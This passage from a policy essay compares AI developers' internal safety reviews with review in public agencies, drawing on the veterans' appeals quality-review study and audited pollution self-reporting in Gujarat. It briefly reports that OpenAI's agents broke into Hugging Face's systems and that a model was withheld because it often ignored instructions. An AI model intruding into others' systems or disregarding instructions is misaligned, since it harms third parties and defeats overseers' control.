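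Ball and Ramakrishnan do not specify the duties, which could be light or heavy under their structure. They think gathering evidence is perhaps the main task of frontier regulation for now, so that officials and the public can understand the risks before anyone tries to settle the rules. A spending threshold would miss a small company that built something dangerous cheaply, for instance by copying a larger company's methods. It also would not, by itself, make a company's reports candid. A regulator with authority over the whole company would still need people who could recognise a bad safety decision.

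## How AI developers differ from public agencies

Much of the argument on all three sides is based on public agencies. Like an agency's staff, a developer's staff apply written standards to uncertain facts and report up a hierarchy. But a developer differs from an agency in its purpose, whom it employs, who can object to its decisions, and how many decisions it makes. Some of these differences make its decisions more accurate than an agency's would be, and others make them less accurate.

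### Purpose and competition

Congress tells a benefits agency to pay everyone who qualifies and nobody else. The agency earns nothing by wrongly paying or refusing a claim, although a government that wants to cut spending can push its staff towards refusing claims. An AI developer, by contrast, profits from releasing a model. In an open letter to researchers at the leading AI companies, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2026) accepts that the companies' chief executives face real pressure from shareholders and competitors.

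An agency also has no rivals. If it rejects an unfounded claim, no competing agency will pay it. A developer may believe that a competitor will soon release an equally dangerous model, so that waiting would prevent only part of the harm. Let *s* be the share of the harm that would happen anyway. The break-even probability, above which the developer should hold the model back, then rises from *F* / (*F* + *C*) to

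*F* / (*F* + (1 − *s*) × *C*)

In the earlier example, delaying a harmless model cost $10 million, releasing a dangerous one cost $990 million, and the break-even point was a 1 percent chance of danger. If 80 percent of the harm would happen anyway because a rival would go ahead, releasing a dangerous model adds only $198 million, and the break-even point rises to 4.8 percent. A developer that estimates a 3 percent chance that its model is dangerous will now release it, although it has learned nothing new about the model. This reasoning is sound if the rival would in fact go ahead. But the rival may be reasoning the same way, in which case each company's release confirms the other's prediction. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes such a trap, in which everyone involved seems to believe that the risk is real but nobody believes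 they can stop alone.

Commercial pressure sometimes favours caution. At the end of September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was unreliable and often ignored instructions, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Those faults make a model a bad product as well as a dangerous one. Customers would have much less reason to complain about a reliable model that was also good at helping criminals, so for that kind of risk the profit motive makes developers more likely to clear an unsafe model.

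### Skill, pay and computing power

Developers know their own models best and have the computing power to repeat a test thousands of times. In a letter urging staff to leave, Bengio concedes that they have access to vastly more information and resources than the public does.

Governments would struggle to hire the people who work at AI developers. The pay scale for most white-collar US federal staff stops just short of $200,000 a year. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, had nearly $2 million in vested equity. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* notes that Anthropic's recent stock market listing made many of its employees millionaires. A developer's own team will probably be right more often than an agency's on questions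 such as whether a model can build a working cyberattack.

Pay in company shares can also bias the team's judgment, because an employee whose savings are mostly in those shares may lose money when a launch is delayed. People can deceive themselves even without money at stake. Bengio writes that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he needed to believe that the work he loved was harmless.

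Technical skill also differs from skill in running a hazardous operation. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in the autumn of 2026, wants AI companies to draw on experts from fields such as nuclear engineering and aviation, where engineers design systems so that no single human error or broken part leads to disaster. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* quotes Robinson as saying that OpenAI and its competitors work with "far less redundancy and rigor". Some public agencies have supervised nuclear plants and airlines for decades, so government may have more of this expertise than AI developers do.

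### Reasons, records and rule changes

An American agency that denies a benefit must normally explain why. If the claimant goes to court, judges assess the decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time, and its lawyers cannot substitute better ones later. Having to write down reasons makes decisions more accurate when it exposes a gap the decision-maker had overlooked.

Agencies have also had a long time to develop good habits, whereas AI developers published their first safety frameworks in 2023. In 1941 a government committee found common principles in how agencies worked, including consistency, notice to the people affected, protection against bias, and the separation of functions such as investigating and judging. *Federal Administration and Administrative Law in the Gilded Age* (Mashaw, 2010) finds the same practices in the late nineteenth century, when courts did little to impose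 them.

Developers often have better factual records than agencies. A developer can store every prompt, test result and reviewer's decision, whereas an agency's disability file may lack a crucial medical report. The reasoning behind a developer's decision is harder to recover than the facts. California requires risk summaries, for example, but they need not include objections from the developer's own staff.

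Developers can also change their rules faster than agencies can, and they have more need to. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of one major model release roughly every 110 days. Agencies can move quickly too, but outsiders can sue to stop them. In 2014 the US Secretary of Homeland Security sent staff memos that would have made millions of undocumented immigrants eligible for relief from deportation. Metzger and Stack recount that Texas and other states sued, and the courts blocked the policy because the department had skipped the public procedure for making rules. Nobody could bring a similar suit when Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in 2026, though that freedom helps accuracy only when a company uses it to improve its standards.

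### Who can challenge a mistake

People who claim disability benefits know a lot about their own condition. If the agency wrongly refuses them, they get a letter, can see that the decision is wrong, and can appeal. Many never do, which was Mashaw's objection to relying on hearings, but the agency still receives a steady supply of complaints from people who know the facts. The people a dangerous model puts at risk are mostly strangers to the developer. They don't know that anyone has made a decision about them, and nobody could list them beforehand.

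| Mistake | Who bears the cost | Do they know about it? | What can they do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency wrongly refuses a benefit | The claimant | Yes | Appeal |
| Agency wrongly grants a benefit | Taxpayers | No | Rely on auditors to find it |
| Developer wrongly bans an account | The user | Yes, though perhaps not the reason | Ask the company to reconsider |
| Developer releases a dangerous model | Mostly strangers | Usually not until they suffer harm | Sue afterwards, if they can trace the cause |
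| Developer withholds a safe model | People it would have helped | Rarely | Very little |

Even a sophisticated victim may not know whom to blame. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its agents had done it, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

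The people who lose from caution are much easier to identify than the people it protects. In June 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from the public. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that a legal technology firm sued over the controls, and that the Commerce Department rescinded them by the end of the month. Anyone the models might have endangered had no way of knowing it, and so had no reason to go to court to defend the controls.

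Agencies and developers therefore both hear mainly from people who have been refused something, but these complaints are more useful to an agency because they reveal wrongful refusals, which the Supreme Court in *Goldberg* considered the worse kind of error. A developer learns from them about false alarms, such as a blocked user or a delayed product, but almost nothing about false clearances, which could kill people. Hearings like those in *Goldberg* could make account bans more accurate but would do very little to improve release decisions.

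### Counting errors when there are few decisions

Quality assurance suits an organisation that makes many similar decisions. The Social Security Administration decides well over a million disability claims a year, and Mashaw shows that federal officials handled military pensions on a massive scale in the nineteenth century. AI developers make far fewer release decisions. Robinson, who spent three and a half years at OpenAI, led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

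Suppose, generously, that a developer makes 12 release decisions a year, that each has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and that an infallible auditor later checks them all. The chance that the auditor finds no errors is

0.9¹² ≈ 0.28

A developer that gets a tenth of its releases wrong would have a perfect record in more than one year out of four. A clean year would not rule out a much worse error rate either, since a developer that gets 22 percent of its releases wrong would still have a 5 percent chance of making no mistakes that year.

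It is harder still to tell whether a reform has worked. Suppose the developer changes its review procedure and wants to know whether its error rate has fallen from 10 percent to 5 percent. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference (the study's power) and no more than a 5 percent chance of seeing one that isn't there (its significance level). The number of decisions needed in each group is approximately

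*n* = [1.96 × √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84 × √(*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*))]² / (*a* − *b*)²

where *a* and *b* are the two error rates and *m* is their average. With *a* = 0.10, *b* = 0.05 and *m* = 0.075, the answer is about 434. The developer would need 434 decisions under the old procedure and another 434 under the new one. At 12 a year, each group would take 36 years. Six developers that pooled their results could fill each group in six years, but they would be mixing different models, standards and reviewers, and the models would have changed completely in the meantime.

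Account enforcement is much closer to Mashaw's setting. A company that reviews 10,000 flagged conversations a month, as in the earlier example, could sample 434 decisions from before a change and 434 from after it, and have an answer within weeks. But a large caseload helps less when errors are rare. If one in a thousand cleared conversations came from someone planning an attack, a random sample of 434 would include none of these conversations about 65 percent of the time. The company would have to check more of the conversations that its reviewers found difficult, and adjust its estimate to account for the uneven sampling.

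A developer can apply quality assurance to the possibly thousands of smaller judgments behind a release decision, such as whether a grader scored a test answer correctly or whether staff were right to dismiss an alert. It can also audit the decision process. Neither method measures how often the final decision is right. Gomez and colleagues point out that an audit of a model soon goes out of date as people find new ways around its safeguards, while an audit of who may approve or override a decision costs less and stays valid longer.

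### Who is already watching

Agencies work under permanent supervision. Congress controls their budgets and can demand documents, courts hear challenges, and inspectors general investigate from within. According to Metzger and Stack, the White House budget office also issues instructions on matters ranging from regulatory analysis to peer review. Because these bodies oversee an agency year after year, they can notice when its work gets worse.

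Outside scrutiny of developers has depended much more on invitation. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from another safety organisation work in its offices for six days. In a June 2026 order, the president asked developers to submit advanced models for federal review before release, but they may refuse. Short visits can establish what happened in one incident, but they are a poor way to learn how often a company makes wrong decisions.

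Compulsory scrutiny of AI developers is increasing. The Standard relays a report that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes promises of subpoenas and oversight from Democrats, who won both houses of Congress in November. For now, outsiders are still less likely to discover a developer's mistakes than an agency's, so a developer's accuracy depends more on whether its own staff speak up.

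### Staff who can be dismissed

A US agency must usually give a tenured civil servant written notice with specific reasons and a chance to respond before dismissing them. A dismissed employee can appeal to an independent board. Most American companies employ people at will, meaning they can dismiss someone for any lawful reason without explaining it. This contrast has weakened because the Trump administration has moved to take civil service protections away from many officials who influence policy.

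Three dismissals at OpenAI show the effect of this difference. On 11 September 2026, Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher there, wrote on X that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. About three weeks later, OpenAI fired him and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation. He wrote that a manager told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details, and that "nothing was put in writing" (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Wang said the company fired her for opening an executive's email, and that she could see it only because the IT department had never removed her access.

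OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement from its research leaders, who said that a thorough investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what they had described. A company needs to protect its secrets, and the public evidence does not establish which account is right. A civil servant could have obtained the charges in writing and asked an independent body to rule on them.

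The firings' effect on the remaining staff matters more for accuracy than who was right. In an open letter, the three fired OpenAI researchers said that the company's statements about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. An employee who thinks a safety test is flawed may keep quiet if it seems unclear what they may say and to whom. However, tenure makes incompetent staff harder to replace, and a developer can rebuild a weak team much faster than an agency can.

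### When dissent takes the form of resignation

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organisation's decline in two ways: they can leave, or they can stay and complain. He warned that those who care most about quality may leave first, and the organisation then loses the complaints most likely to bring improvement.

Jacob Coxon, who worked on training new models at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and left the industry. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and gave up equity that would have started to vest two months later. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners".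 His resignation is therefore evidence of what one insider expected, not of any particular bad decision.

Anthropic made no immediate comment, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's account. But Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", Stanciuc reports. A senior employee could evidently say this in public and keep his job, which is a good sign for internal debate, though agreeing about a general danger is easier than blocking a launch.

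Robinson's resignation bore more directly on the decisions, because he had written the reports that explain OpenAI's releases to the public. He blamed the company's culture, which he thought was too optimistic about fixing problems as they arose. According to Tom's Hardware, he also said he should have stayed to fight for fundamental change, but that the speed of work made this next to impossible. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports OpenAI's reply that it was working with more outside evaluators, improving its monitoring, and pausing training or holding back models when it needed to slow down.

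A safety review can become much less likely to catch a flaw when sceptical reviewers leave. Suppose five such reviewers each have an independent 30 percent chance of noticing a particular flaw in a safety case. The chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. If three leave and their replacements never look for such flaws, the chance falls to 1 − 0.7², or 51 percent. Equally critical replacements would restore the original chance, but only after they had learned how the company works. Departures have been frequent enough for this to matter. Fortune (2024) listed a series of safety researchers who had left OpenAI that year, and the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team resigned in February 2026, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*.

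On 8 October 2026, Bengio nevertheless urged staff who put safety first to leave. He argued that safety work inside the companies does not slow the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also quoted Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted that the race would continue and focused on making their own work as safe as they could. If such staff never change a decision, little accuracy is lost when they leave. Bengio has an interest here, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit that builds AI meant to be safe by design, and his letter asks readers to join efforts like it.

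His advice would improve safety decisions only if the people who leave can still influence those decisions. A former employee who joins a regulator with the power to inspect models could use everything they know. Someone who joins an organisation without access to the companies' unreleased models keeps their general knowledge but cannot check the evidence for the next release. A resignation can alarm the public (Coxon's post had more than 115 million views), but it rarely gives outsiders the test results they would need to judge a decision. Accuracy therefore suffers more from the loss of sceptical staff when external law is weak.

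### Whistleblower protection as a substitute for tenure

Legislators could make it safer to stay and object by protecting whistleblowers, people who report wrongdoing or danger at their own organisation. Most federal civil servants have tenure, and a 1989 act also protects them as whistleblowers. Ordinary whistleblower laws help AI staff much less, because they generally cover only reports of lawbreaking. Sayidali and colleagues note that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this in 2024, since many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. Staff could also lose money by speaking out. Kokotajlo risked his equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI, although the company backed down after press coverage.

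California's SB 53 addresses part of the problem by protecting reports of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. But it covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with suitable authority. An engineer who came across a danger by chance might not qualify, and a report to METR would fall outside these channels. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility.

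A bill before Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be a security vulnerability, a violation of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed its passage in September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

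Even under a broad statute, an employee would still struggle to prove why the company acted. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company cited an unrelated complaint about her conduct, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody in such a position can prove retaliation, and that coworkers draw their own conclusions.

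Whistleblower protection also covers a narrower range of dissent than tenure does. It can help an employee who knows the company has hidden a dangerous test result, but it does much less for a reviewer who thinks a model is 4 percent likely to be dangerous when the rest of the committee says 1 percent. That reviewer has no wrongdoing to report and may be mistaken, but the committee will make better decisions if people can routinely voice such disagreements without risking their jobs.

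## Does internal review catch errors in public agencies?

If Mashaw's case for quality assurance is right, an agency that adopts it should make better decisions. The most direct test comes from the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which for years randomly selected draft decisions for its reviewers to check. Because the selection was random, any clear difference in how checked and unchecked cases later fared would have to come from the review.

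### The veterans' appeals experiment

Veterans who disagree with the Department of Veterans Affairs about their benefits can appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which is part of the department. The Congressional Research Service's *The Board of Veterans' Appeals* explains that nobody argues against the veteran there, and that the Board generally considers the record afresh. A veteran who still disagrees can appeal to the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, which is independent of the department. The court can uphold the Board's decision, reverse it, or send it back for a new one.

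The Board began its quality review programme in 1998 to measure its accuracy and reduce the number of cases the court sent back. Staff attorneys read a random sample of the judges' drafts before they went out. When they found a legal error, they wrote a memorandum to the judge, who could then correct the draft. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, used the Board's internal records on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. During that period, 5 to 10 percent of drafts went to the reviewers. One of the researchers, David Ames, had run the review office and had begun to suspect that its work did not help veterans.

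The study found that review had no appreciable effect. Veterans appealed reviewed and unreviewed decisions about equally often, and the court sent both kinds back about equally often. Even decisions that reviewers had declared free of error were appealed about as often as decisions they had never seen.

Ho and colleagues' finding of no effect is informative only if their study was large enough to detect one. They describe their estimates as precise, and a rough calculation supports them. If reviewers saw 30,000 of the 600,000 decisions and veterans appealed 8 percent of those, close to the recent rate, chance alone would seldom move the reviewed group's appeal rate by more than about 0.3 percentage points. The share of appeals that the court sent back depends on fewer cases, roughly 2,400 in the reviewed group, so chance could move it by nearly 2 points. If the programme had prevented even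 a tenth of these returns, the study would very probably have detected it.

### How the accuracy rate got in the way

The Board also used the programme to calculate its accuracy rate, the share of sampled drafts without errors. For more than a decade, it told Congress and the public that this rate was between 91 and 95 percent. Every memorandum that might have improved a decision also lowered the published rate. Ho and colleagues concluded from internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design, because scoring well on accuracy conflicted with correcting errors. *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, adds that the agency's performance measures affected its funding.

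The reviewers' job was to look for errors that would lead the court to reverse a decision or send it back, but they found far fewer than the court did. In SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, two of the researchers, Daniel Ho and David Marcus, write that the reviewers identified defective reasoning at one-sixth of the court's rate in the same decisions. When veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had passed as error-free, the court reversed or sent back about three quarters of them.

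Reviewers who object to few drafts cannot prevent the court from sending many back, however good their advice is, unless the drafts they object to are especially likely to be returned. Suppose they check 30,000 drafts and object to 6 percent, or 1,800, and the court would eventually send back 1,800 of the 30,000. If the drafts they criticise are no more likely than the rest to come back, only about 108 drafts are in both groups. The judges could fix every fault the reviewers pointed out and still prevent only about 6 percent of the returns.

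There is a reasonable argument for concentrating on clear errors. Mashaw pointed out in 1980 that refusing benefits to someone who is plainly disabled does much more harm than a mistake about a borderline claimant, and that borderline mistakes are harder to detect. But the Board published its count of clear errors as if it were an accuracy rate.

In 2002 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, told the Board that it was understating its accuracy by counting formatting errors that would never lead the court to reverse or return a decision. Leaving them out would have raised the 2001 rate from 87 to 92 percent. GAO reported that by 2005 the Board was excluding such errors. Excluding them was sensible, but it made the published rate depend on how well reviewers could predict the court's objections, and they predicted them badly.

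The judges were also short of time. Ho and Marcus report that each judge had to decide 25 to 30 cases a week, and that a typical case had thousands of pages of exhibits. One judge told them, "I could have integrity here or I could stay employed." The Board decided 62 percent more cases in 2018 than in 2017, yet it reported an accuracy rate of 94 percent.

### What the court's figures measure

The Board's 94 percent and the court's figure count different things, so the court's figure does not show that three quarters of the Board's decisions were wrong. In its reply to such criticism, included in GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), the Board fairly points out that veterans appeal less than 8 percent of its decisions and that the court reverses only one or two dozen a year.

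| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 91.9 percent "accurate" (2022, newer type of appeal) | Sampled drafts in which the Board's own reviewers found no error |
| Over 80 percent sent back (2019–2022) | Appealed decisions that the court returned to the Board in whole or in part |
| About 6 percent sent back | The same returns as a share of all the Board's decisions |
| Less than half of 1 percent reversed | Appeals in which the court overturned the Board's decision outright |

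Out of every 100 Board decisions, about 8 are appealed to the court, and the court sends about 6 back. It doesn't review the other 92, so the share of the Board's decisions that are defective by the court's standard could be anywhere from 6 to 98 percent. Veterans and their lawyers choose to appeal cases they expect to win, so the rate at which the court sends cases back probably overstates the share of bad decisions. But Ho, Marcus and Gerald Ray, a former Social Security official, noted in a 2021 draft report for ACUS that errors in the veterans' study were about as common among cases that nobody appealed as among all cases.

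A return also does not show that the veteran should have won. About three quarters of the reasons for returning cases concern inadequate explanations, and a judge who explains the decision properly the second time may reach the same result. Many returns come from an agreement between the veteran's representative and the department's lawyers, which the court's clerk approves without a judge examining the case. The Board dismisses these agreements as the parties' subjective opinions, but court officials told GAO that they generally involve an admission that the department made a legal or factual error or needs more information.

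*Misunderstanding Chenery* (Ridgway and Ames, 2018) argues that the court's approach rests on a misreading of basic administrative law and that most of the court's output is wasted effort. Ames ran the Board's review office, so he evidently distrusted both the internal check and the external one. If he and Ridgway are right, the experiment is limited, because quality review might have made some decisions more accurate in ways that the court's returns did not reflect. The programme still failed at its declared goal of reducing returns, and its reviewers were far more lenient than the court whose judgment they were trying to predict.

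### What the auditors found later

GAO examined the programme again in 2023 and found many of the same problems. Reviewers looked only for errors that the Board called "undebatable", and a majority of the review team and its chief had to agree before they could tell a judge about one. The judge could ignore the advice. Nobody recorded whether judges corrected the errors before the decisions reached veterans, so the Board could not tell whether its reviews changed anything.

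The published rate was also poorly documented. One official calculated it, and nobody checked the work. The Board had lost the original error counts for two of the four years GAO examined, and it supplied two versions of other error data that differed in ways officials could not explain. The Board had not studied why the court sent so many cases back. GAO wanted the Board to examine whether judges decided similar cases consistently, but the Board objected that this would threaten the judges' independence.

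The Board has made some changes under pressure from GAO. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), a web page updated since, reports that in December 2024 the Board adopted a written procedure under which a second official certifies the figures and judges must say whether they will correct each error. The Board also renamed its accuracy rate a "quality assurance rate", a less misleading name. As of March 2025, it had not finished the work GAO wanted on the causes of errors and still disagreed with GAO about studying consistency.

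According to GAO, Board officials said judges rejected only 0.35 percent of the reviewers' feedback between October 2023 and April 2024. This could mean that the feedback was excellent, or that reviewers raised only points no judge would dispute, as their instructions required. Outside auditors have clearly improved the Board's record-keeping, but there is no comparable evidence yet that its decisions are more accurate.

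### Help from members of Congress

Congress oversees the Board as a whole, but for years the accuracy rate available to it was misleading. Its members also intervene in individual cases, usually through staff who write to the agency on behalf of a voter. Gailmard, Ho and Krass studied more than two million veterans' appeals from 2003 to 2017 in *Congressional Intervention in Agency Adjudication*. Members had inquired about 4 to 11 percent of the cases that the Board advanced on its docket and resolved. Veterans were twice as likely to get expedited treatment when a member inquired for them.

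Congressional inquiries are an external influence, and they evidently affect an agency that receives far more cases than any court could examine. But a faster decision is not necessarily more accurate. An inquiry could improve accuracy if it drew attention to a fact the Board had missed, and Gailmard and colleagues note that congressional staff may present a claimant's story in a form that is easier for an agency to use. Mashaw was more sceptical, and wrote in *Bureaucratic Justice* that inquiries almost never contained information about the claim and took up the agency's time. Inquiries, like appeals, also depend on who complains, so a veteran who never thought of writing to Congress has to wait longer than one with an equally urgent case who did.

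### Combining inside and outside checks

A 2020 companion article to the veterans' study, by the same four researchers, argued that making mass decision-making accurate would take a combination of outside intervention, internal management, and oversight by the people with a stake in the decisions. Neither court-imposed remedies nor internal management would be enough alone, it argued.

The later report for ACUS explains how internal and outside review can support each other. Reviewers from inside an agency may hesitate to criticise colleagues or superiors, while staff may not trust advice from outsiders. An agency can more safely use knowledgeable insiders as reviewers if independent evaluators can examine the data behind the reviews. Staff may also take criticism more seriously if they know that someone without a stake in the numbers has checked the programme. The Regulatory Review's *Improving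 the Quality of Mass Justice* (2022), by the same three writers, recommends that agencies consider publishing their decision data with names removed, so that researchers can test whether quality assurance works. The veterans' study depended on data that outside researchers had never had before.

Other internal programmes look more promising. Social Security's Appeals Council, which reviews the decisions of the agency's judges, used 156 types of error to classify its reasons for sending cases back. Staff then mapped the errors by office and judge, so they could distinguish one judge's misunderstanding from an ambiguous policy that confused everyone. The agency also built software that checks draft decisions for more than 30 possible errors. The agency found that cases moved faster and contained fewer errors after judges adopted the software, though nobody had rigorously evaluated it. The best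 evidence comes from a field experiment in which health inspectors visited premises together and reviewed each other's work. Their inspections became more accurate and consistent. The inspectors learned from each other during the work, whereas the veterans' judges received a memorandum about a nearly finished draft.

Social Security's history also shows that even capable reviewers will miss important mistakes if their rules direct them to the wrong ones. In the early 1980s, a review programme initially targeted judges who granted benefits unusually often. Checking only for wrongly granted benefits will push judges to deny more claims. The programme ended after lawsuits and political opposition. Hausman (2020), in *Reviewing Administrative Review*, found that the Appeals Council was too deferential in that it could not reassess the facts of a case as a whole, but not deferential enough in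 that it had to reverse decisions for harmless errors.

### Reconsideration and appeal in the United Kingdom

British government departments often reconsider their own decisions before, or instead of, an appeal to an independent tribunal. The Immigration Act 2014 replaced many immigration appeals with administrative review, in which another Home Office official checks the refusal for casework errors. Disability benefit claimants must usually ask the Department for Work and Pensions to reconsider before they can appeal. In both systems, challenges have succeeded much less often before officials than before tribunals. For several years, claimants have won most of the disability benefit appeals decided at tribunal hearings, after officials had looked at the claims twice.

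This is a reason to suspect that officials defer too much to their colleagues, but the two success rates are hard to compare because a tribunal sees a different set of cases. Suppose 1,000 claimants ask for reconsideration and officials change 200 decisions, a success rate of 20 percent. Of the remaining 800, 500 give up and 300 appeal, and the tribunal finds for 200 of those, or 67 percent. The tribunal's rate is more than three times as high, yet each stage has helped the same number of people. The officials did much better than the comparison suggests if most of the 500 who gave up had weak cases, but worse if many had good cases and were exhausted.

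New evidence makes the comparison even harder. A tribunal can question a disabled claimant in person and may see a doctor's letter that the officials never had. If this evidence shows that the refusal was wrong, a more careful reading of the original file might still not have revealed the mistake. Administrative review in immigration mostly relies on evidence already submitted, so it would find fewer errors than a full appeal even if the officials were completely impartial.

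Higher-Level Review at the US Department of Veterans Affairs avoids the problem of new evidence, because a more senior official decides the claim again on the same record. CCK Law's *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act* cites department figures showing that the share of claims granted rose from 14.5 percent in 2019 to 24.2 percent in 2025. The law firm thinks reviewers may have become more willing to disagree with their colleagues. If so, later reviewers might have granted many of the claims that earlier ones refused. A change in the claims or in the quality of first decisions could also explain the rise.

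The numbers also support Mashaw's point about scale. Reviewers granted 68,853 claims in 2025, while the veterans' court has recently received 7,000 to 9,000 appeals a year.

### A developer that grades its own safety reviews

The Board had no product to sell, yet its reviewers counted errors leniently once the count became a public measure of success. Removing the profit motive from an AI developer's safety reviews would therefore not be enough to make the results trustworthy. A company reviewer who finds a serious flaw may delay a launch and also spoil the company's record of sound decisions. If the company publishes that record or ties managers' pay to it, its reviewers have a reason to find fewer flaws.

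A developer could reduce this conflict by separating the staff who correct safety reviews from those who score them. It could also give outside evaluators a random sample of the same reviews, with the same evidence and written standard, and compare how many faults each group finds. If the outsiders found six times as many, the developer's own pass rate would mean little, even if the outsiders were sometimes wrong. The developer would need to keep the original data and publish its definition of an error, since changing the definition can move the rate by several points even when decisions don't improve.

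The comparison is limited because the Board's programme was one design in one agency, where reviewers judged legal reasoning in a small sample of late drafts. A developer can review every major release, start while the model is still in training, and repeat a disputed test. A failed test is also harder to dismiss than a weak paragraph in a legal opinion. The veterans' study also does not show that a court or regulator would make better release decisions than a developer, because it compared reviewed decisions with unreviewed ones, not with decisions made by outsiders.

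Lenient review would be harder to detect at an AI developer. Researchers could expose the Board's leniency because an independent court had judged many of the same decisions. No outside body routinely reconsiders whether a developer should have released a model, so equally lenient safety reviews could continue for years without anyone being able to measure how lenient they are.

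## Does self-checking work in other private industries?

Companies that check their own risks are in one respect more like AI developers than the Board of Veterans' Appeals is, because they make money from what they check. In several industries, researchers have compared companies' reports about a risk with outside measurements of it, such as the dust leaving a factory's chimney or the share of borrowers who defaulted.

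### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for factories that could pollute heavily. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and water, and reported to the state regulator. An audit firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify dishonest auditors. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At that price, some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

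Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator at 473 plants. They chose about half of the plants at random and changed four things there:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee that covered the cost of the work
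- engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of those plants, without warning the auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for dust, while the engineers found that 59 percent did. Across all pollutants, the engineers found 44 percent of readings over the limit and the auditors reported about 16 percent, so the auditors missed roughly two violations out of three. Day-to-day variation in pollution would have produced errors in both directions, but these errors mostly favoured the factory. Auditors reported readings in a narrow band just below the dust limit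 for 73 percent of plants, where a report was least likely to attract attention.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. By the same calculation as before, auditors now missed roughly one violation in seven. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at plants that didn't choose or pay them, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

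The factories in the new system also reduced their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, it had punished about a tenth of the plants by cutting off their utilities. Making audits more honest would probably have changed much less if nobody had acted on the results.

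Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when pay for accuracy began, which suggests the pay mattered, although that comparison was not randomised. The trial also covered only small and medium-sized factories in one Indian state. Still, it is unusually direct evidence about the White House Accord, which lets each AI company choose and pay its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories could under the old system.

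### Banks that estimate their own risk

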